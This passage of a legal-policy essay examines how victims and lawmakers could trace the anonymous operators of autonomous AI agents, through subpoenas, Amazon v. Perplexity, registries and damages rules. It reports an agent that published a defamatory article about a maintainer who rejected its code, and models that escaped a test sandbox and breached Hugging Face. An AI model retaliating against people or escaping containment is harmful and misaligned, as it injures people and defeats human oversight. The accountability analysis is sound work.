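The article was 1,100 words long. Its author called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for AI agents that work for long periods without supervision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on his site, The Shamblog, Shambaugh used public GitHub data to show that the account had been active for 59 hours, day and night, and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show what the operator had told the software to do.

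GitHub's terms allow automated accounts if a person sets one up and accepts responsibility for it, but that person only has to provide a working email address. So GitHub had an email address and some connection records, and Shambaugh had neither. He asked the operator to come forward and suggested a way to prove ownership without giving a name. The operator would send him a secret key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

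The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reproduces Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The operator had supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

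Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Outsiders can't make a much better estimate, because the only independent record was the activity on GitHub and the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider saw everything.

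The agent's GitHub account is now inactive, and its operator has stayed anonymous. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He contrasts the operator's anonymity with the case of Ars Technica, a news site that covered the story using quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Its readers knew whom to blame, and the reporter apologised.

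MJ Rathbun had never hidden that it was an AI agent, so a rule requiring bots to disclose that they are bots would have given Shambaugh no new information.

### What a lawsuit could have uncovered

Shambaugh could have sued for defamation without a name, as people sue an unknown police officer. In a U.S. court it would go roughly like this:

1. He sues "John Doe" and asks for permission to demand documents early. Since *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey decision, many courts have first required the claimant to notify the anonymous speaker and produce evidence for the claim, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech.
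2. He sends GitHub a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, asking for the account's email address and the internet addresses it used.
3. He sends another subpoena to the company that supplied those internet addresses and asks for the customer's name and billing details.
4. He amends the lawsuit to name the operator.

Any of these steps could fail. Calling someone prejudiced may be an opinion, which isn't defamation, so Shambaugh would have had to rely on the article's factual errors. The operator might have connected through a service that hides internet addresses and keeps no logs. Many states also give people only a year to sue for defamation. He couldn't have started with the model providers, because he didn't know which ones the operator used.

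Copyright owners can get an alleged infringer's identity faster, because section 512(h) of the U.S. copyright statute lets a court clerk issue a subpoena for it without a judge examining the claim. Congress could extend that procedure to harm by AI agents, but then anyone who wanted to unmask a critic could allege that an AI agent had written the criticism. Waiting for a judge to review the claim seems worthwhile when the harm is speech, but less so when an agent has taken money or deleted files.

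If a company innocently becomes involved in someone else's wrongdoing, an English court can order it to identify the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 case about importers who had infringed a patent.

The second case involved a victim with far more technical skill. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, but it still didn't know which model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. OpenAI's models had escaped from the isolated environment where it was testing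 them.

A victim can therefore have an excellent record of what an agent did but be unable to trace the operator from it. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and its own logs to check. AI Frontiers, an AI policy publication, warns that a malicious operator who covers their tracks would be harder to find.

### Who holds the evidence

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Where they get stuck |
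|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Requests, account details, internet address | Refuse or suspend the agent | The agent works inside a customer's own browser |
| Model provider | Prompts, answers, the paying customer | Cut off access and search its logs | The operator runs an open-weight model |
| Hosting company | The customer and the rented machine | Switch the machine off and keep a copy | The operator uses a computer at home |
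| Payment firm | The card or account holder | Block or reverse a payment | The card is stolen, or the agent buys nothing |
| Court | Whatever it can order others to produce | Compel disclosure and award damages | The records are abroad or no longer exist |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Investigate without a lawsuit, and fine | The law doesn't cover this operator |

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the files. No provider then sees the prompts or takes a payment. Shambaugh cites this as a reason the large laboratories' safety measures can't solve the problem alone. But even an agent running on a home computer needs an internet connection and, usually, accounts on other people's websites. A duty to keep records would therefore catch the most operators if it applied to internet providers and those websites.

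Foreign operators are harder to reach. A U.S. court can order GitHub to produce records, but it has little power over a hosting company that does business only in another country. The claimant would have to ask that country's courts for help, which can take many months. It is easier for a claimant abroad to get evidence from an American company, because U.S. courts can order the company to produce it for a foreign lawsuit. This could help a victim in Singapore or Berlin, since many of the largest model, hosting and code companies are American.

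Stolen accounts are especially dangerous because the evidence looks complete but leads to the wrong person. If a thief used the travel vendor's login to run an agent, the website, the model provider and the card company would all name the vendor. Their records would agree only because they all relied on the same login. Investigators would need evidence that doesn't depend on the login, such as where the thief connected from.

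### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can act faster than courts, but they first have to recognise the agent. A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began with this problem. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). So an agent that followed the terms couldn't sign in and buy anything. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store, and that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

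Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California statute. Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, that agents with access to private accounts put customers at risk, so Amazon needed the agents to "transparently identify themselves". Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

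On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that a customer's permission was not permission from Amazon. Stays kept the order from ever taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), and the Ninth Circuit set it aside on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next click. The user's computer then contacts Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, the judges thought the user had accessed the site with Perplexity's tool.

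*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The court limited its ruling to the two hacking statutes and these facts. A court might treat an agent differently if its own servers contact the website directly or if its developer controls it more closely. The legality of a purchase could therefore depend on whether the agent runs in the user's browser or in a data centre.

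The ruling also doesn't permit agents to hide. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since they agreed to those terms. If Amazon has a contract claim against anyone, the easiest target is a user, who may never have read the terms.

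*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon to bar Perplexity on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicts with evidence from its own servers. The August ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the main questions remain open.

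Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse that September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon was able to block Muse without Meta's help, but a small hotel probably couldn't.

### Can competitors shut out agents that identify themselves?

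Convenience is one explanation for Perplexity's reluctance, and competition with Amazon is another. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics fear such companies will use identification rules to keep out rivals. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity said in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements.

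There is evidence for the fear that an agent will be blocked if it identifies itself. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT openly uses when it fetches live information. Agents that didn't identify themselves could still get in.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can decline to work with. The comparison is fair for a restaurant with many competitors, but less convincing for a shop so large that losing access to it could make a shopping agent nearly useless. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, adds that independent agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative web designs, which gives some websites a reason to exclude them.

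If agents must identify themselves, websites can use that information to exclude them, so the duty to identify and the power to exclude need separate rules. Police badges don't create this difficulty, because a driver can't refuse to stop on seeing one. One option is to use pseudonyms here too, so that the agent proves only that its operator is registered. Amazon could then refuse all agents but couldn't single out Perplexity's.

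Another option is to require large platforms to admit agents that meet a standard, as U.S. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, would do. Platforms with more than 50 million U.S. customers would have to let approved agents act on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, according to the news site Forkast. In return, agent providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC-vetted registry for AI agent providers*. This exchange is sensible because honest operators gain access to platforms by identifying themselves.

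### What the law requires now

Most laws in force require disclosure that something is an AI, without asking whose it is.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires some organisations and people who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it. This second duty applies only to "deployers", and the act doesn't count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as one, so a hobbyist's social experiment might be exempt.

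California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if the customers clearly ask, and Maine requires disclosure when a consumer might reasonably think that a business's chatbot is human. None of these laws would have helped Shambaugh, who wasn't buying anything and already knew that he was dealing with an AI.

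California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to large developers of frontier AI. They might cover a company whose model MJ Rathbun used, but not the person running the agent.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem by advising organisations to give each agent an identity and tie it to a responsible person or department. The framework is voluntary, so an operator who ignores it commits no offence.

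Warner's bill would go furthest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces U.S. consumer protection law, would oversee a list of vetted providers, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the U.S. standards agency NIST would choose or develop protocols for checking an agent's identity, registration and actions. A provider with a certificate from a recognised body would be presumed to have complied with the law, though others could rebut that presumption. In March 2026, however, the FTC said existing law was enough to cover AI agents.

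A registry works well for companies that want customers, but it would probably have missed MJ Rathbun, whose operator used free software and wanted nothing from a large shopping site. Car registration works even for unwilling drivers because police can see a missing number plate and stop the car. An agent registry would need similar enforcement, such as a rule that websites may not let unregistered agents spend money or message strangers.

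### Refusals, presumptions and deposits

Refusing service is the easiest sanction to impose and requires no court. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends turning away software that arrives without its operator's digital signature. But he warns that an agent working in a customer's browser may look exactly like the customer, so he also recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the transaction. If the hotel made every booking over $2,000 refundable for a day, it would be safer whether or not it knew who was booking.

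Refusing to deal with an agent has no effect if the agent needs nothing from the victim. Shambaugh had already rejected MJ Rathbun's code, which led to the attack. GitHub could have removed the account, but Shambaugh asked it not to, to preserve a public record. Suspending the account and keeping its data would be better, because deletion may destroy the only evidence of who ran the agent.

Once a victim has found the operator, a presumption against anyone who kept no records would be useful. At present, a U.S. federal court can presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable only if a party lost them on purpose to deprive the other side of them, so the rule doesn't cover an operator who never kept any. A statute could require an operator without records to prove that they neither directed the agent's act nor caused it through carelessness. In a lawsuit over the MJ Rathbun article,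 the operator would then have had to support the claim that they hadn't ordered it.

On the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan (2026) calls for policymakers to require ways of tracing agents before courts have to improvise. She argues that current liability rules assume a single agent, while developers now combine agents from several companies.

The law could also put pressure on whoever is easiest to find. In Britain, a car's registered keeper must tell the police who was driving at the time of an alleged offence, and failing to do so is a separate offence. A similar rule could make a hosting company either name the customer behind a harmful agent or pay part of the loss. Hosts would then demand identity documents from every customer, including people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. Lawmakers could reasonably limit the rule to machines that run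 agents able to spend money or contact strangers.

A deposit can compensate people without identifying the operator. Suppose an operator leaves $5,000 with a payment network before its agent can make bookings. If the agent makes a $2,500 booking and the operator doesn't pay, the hotel claims the money from the deposit. Somebody still has to judge whether the claim is fair, and the deposit has to grow with the number of agents. If a thousand copies share one $5,000 deposit, it will run out after two such unpaid bookings. It would also cover only a small fraction of the cyclist's $300,000, so insurance would be more useful in that case.

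### Why rare punishment has to be heavier

If most operators escape, ordinary damages are too low to deter them. Economists suggest multiplying the damages to make up for this, an argument that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out in detail in 1998. If *H* is the harm and *p* the probability that the victim finds the operator and wins, the damages should be

D = H / p.

Suppose unidentified agents each cause $2,500 of harm and victims identify one operator in four. With ordinary damages, an operator expects to pay 0.25 × $2,500 = $625. If a safeguard that would prevent the harm costs $1,000, the operator saves money by skipping it. If damages are four times the harm, or $10,000, the operator expects to pay 0.25 × $10,000 = $2,500, so the safeguard is worth buying.

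The calculation depends on several things that may not hold:

- **The operator can pay.** Someone with only $3,000 can't lose more than that, so the expected cost is 0.25 × $3,000 = $750, and skipping the safeguard is cheaper again.
- **The court knows the odds.** If victims really catch one operator in ten, damages of $10,000 bring the expected cost to only $1,000. Nobody has good figures on how often people find the operators of harmful agents.
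- **The odds stay the same.** An operator who hides better and halves the risk of discovery to one in eight also halves the expected cost, to $1,250. A fixed multiplier therefore still rewards hiding.

Even a correctly calculated multiplier gives operators no reason to identify themselves. For a $2,500 harm, an operator whom victims can always find pays $2,500. One whom they find a quarter of the time pays four times as much when found, so its expected cost is also $2,500. To make identification cheaper, a court would have to award more than the formula gives when the operator hid. Damages of five times the harm would raise the hidden operator's expected cost to $3,125. The Illinois Bivens Act applies this idea more loosely by letting courts consider an officer's mask when setting punitive damages.

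Multiplied damages also compensate victims badly. Of four victims, one collects $10,000 and the other three get nothing. A legislature could direct the extra $7,500 into a fund for the other three, which would give each of them the $2,500 they lost.

U.S. courts would resist large multipliers. They normally award punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness, and leaving an agent unsupervised may not qualify. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A fourfold total is well within that limit, because the punitive part is only three times the compensation. If victims caught one operator in twenty, the formula would require punitive damages of nineteen times the compensation. But the Court suggested in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury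 is hard to detect, and a claimant could argue that a hidden operator raises the same problem.

### When a government runs the agent

Suppose California required every AI agent that contacts its residents to carry an ID linked to its operator, and a federal immigration agency sent messages there through an agent with an invented name. The agency's obvious defence would be intergovernmental immunity. California would have a stronger argument than it had for its badge law, because the ID rule would apply to every operator, which makes it more like a traffic law. Its argument would be stronger still if a private contractor ran the agent. Even so, a court might side with the agency.

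A victim who learned that a federal agency operated the agent might still recover nothing. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims for libel and misrepresentation, so Shambaugh couldn't have used it to make the United States pay if a federal agency's agent had published the article about him.

Foreign governments have similar protection in U.S. courts under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The act allows lawsuits over commercial activity, so the hotel could probably sue a foreign ministry whose agent booked rooms and didn't pay. It also allows some claims for injuries in the United States, but not for libel. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his activity for months. A federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because the wrong hadn't taken place entirely within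 the United States. A government whose agent ran on a server abroad would have the same defence.

Governments also write exceptions for themselves. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Article 50 generally doesn't require disclosure from systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Like the undercover exceptions in the badge rules, these have an obvious purpose, since a police agent posing as a buyer of stolen goods can't identify itself. Even where agents are exempt from public disclosure, a legislature could still require its own agencies to log every agent they run and give a judge or an independent inspector access to the log. The government that runs the agents would have to make that rule, because another government would struggle to enforce it.
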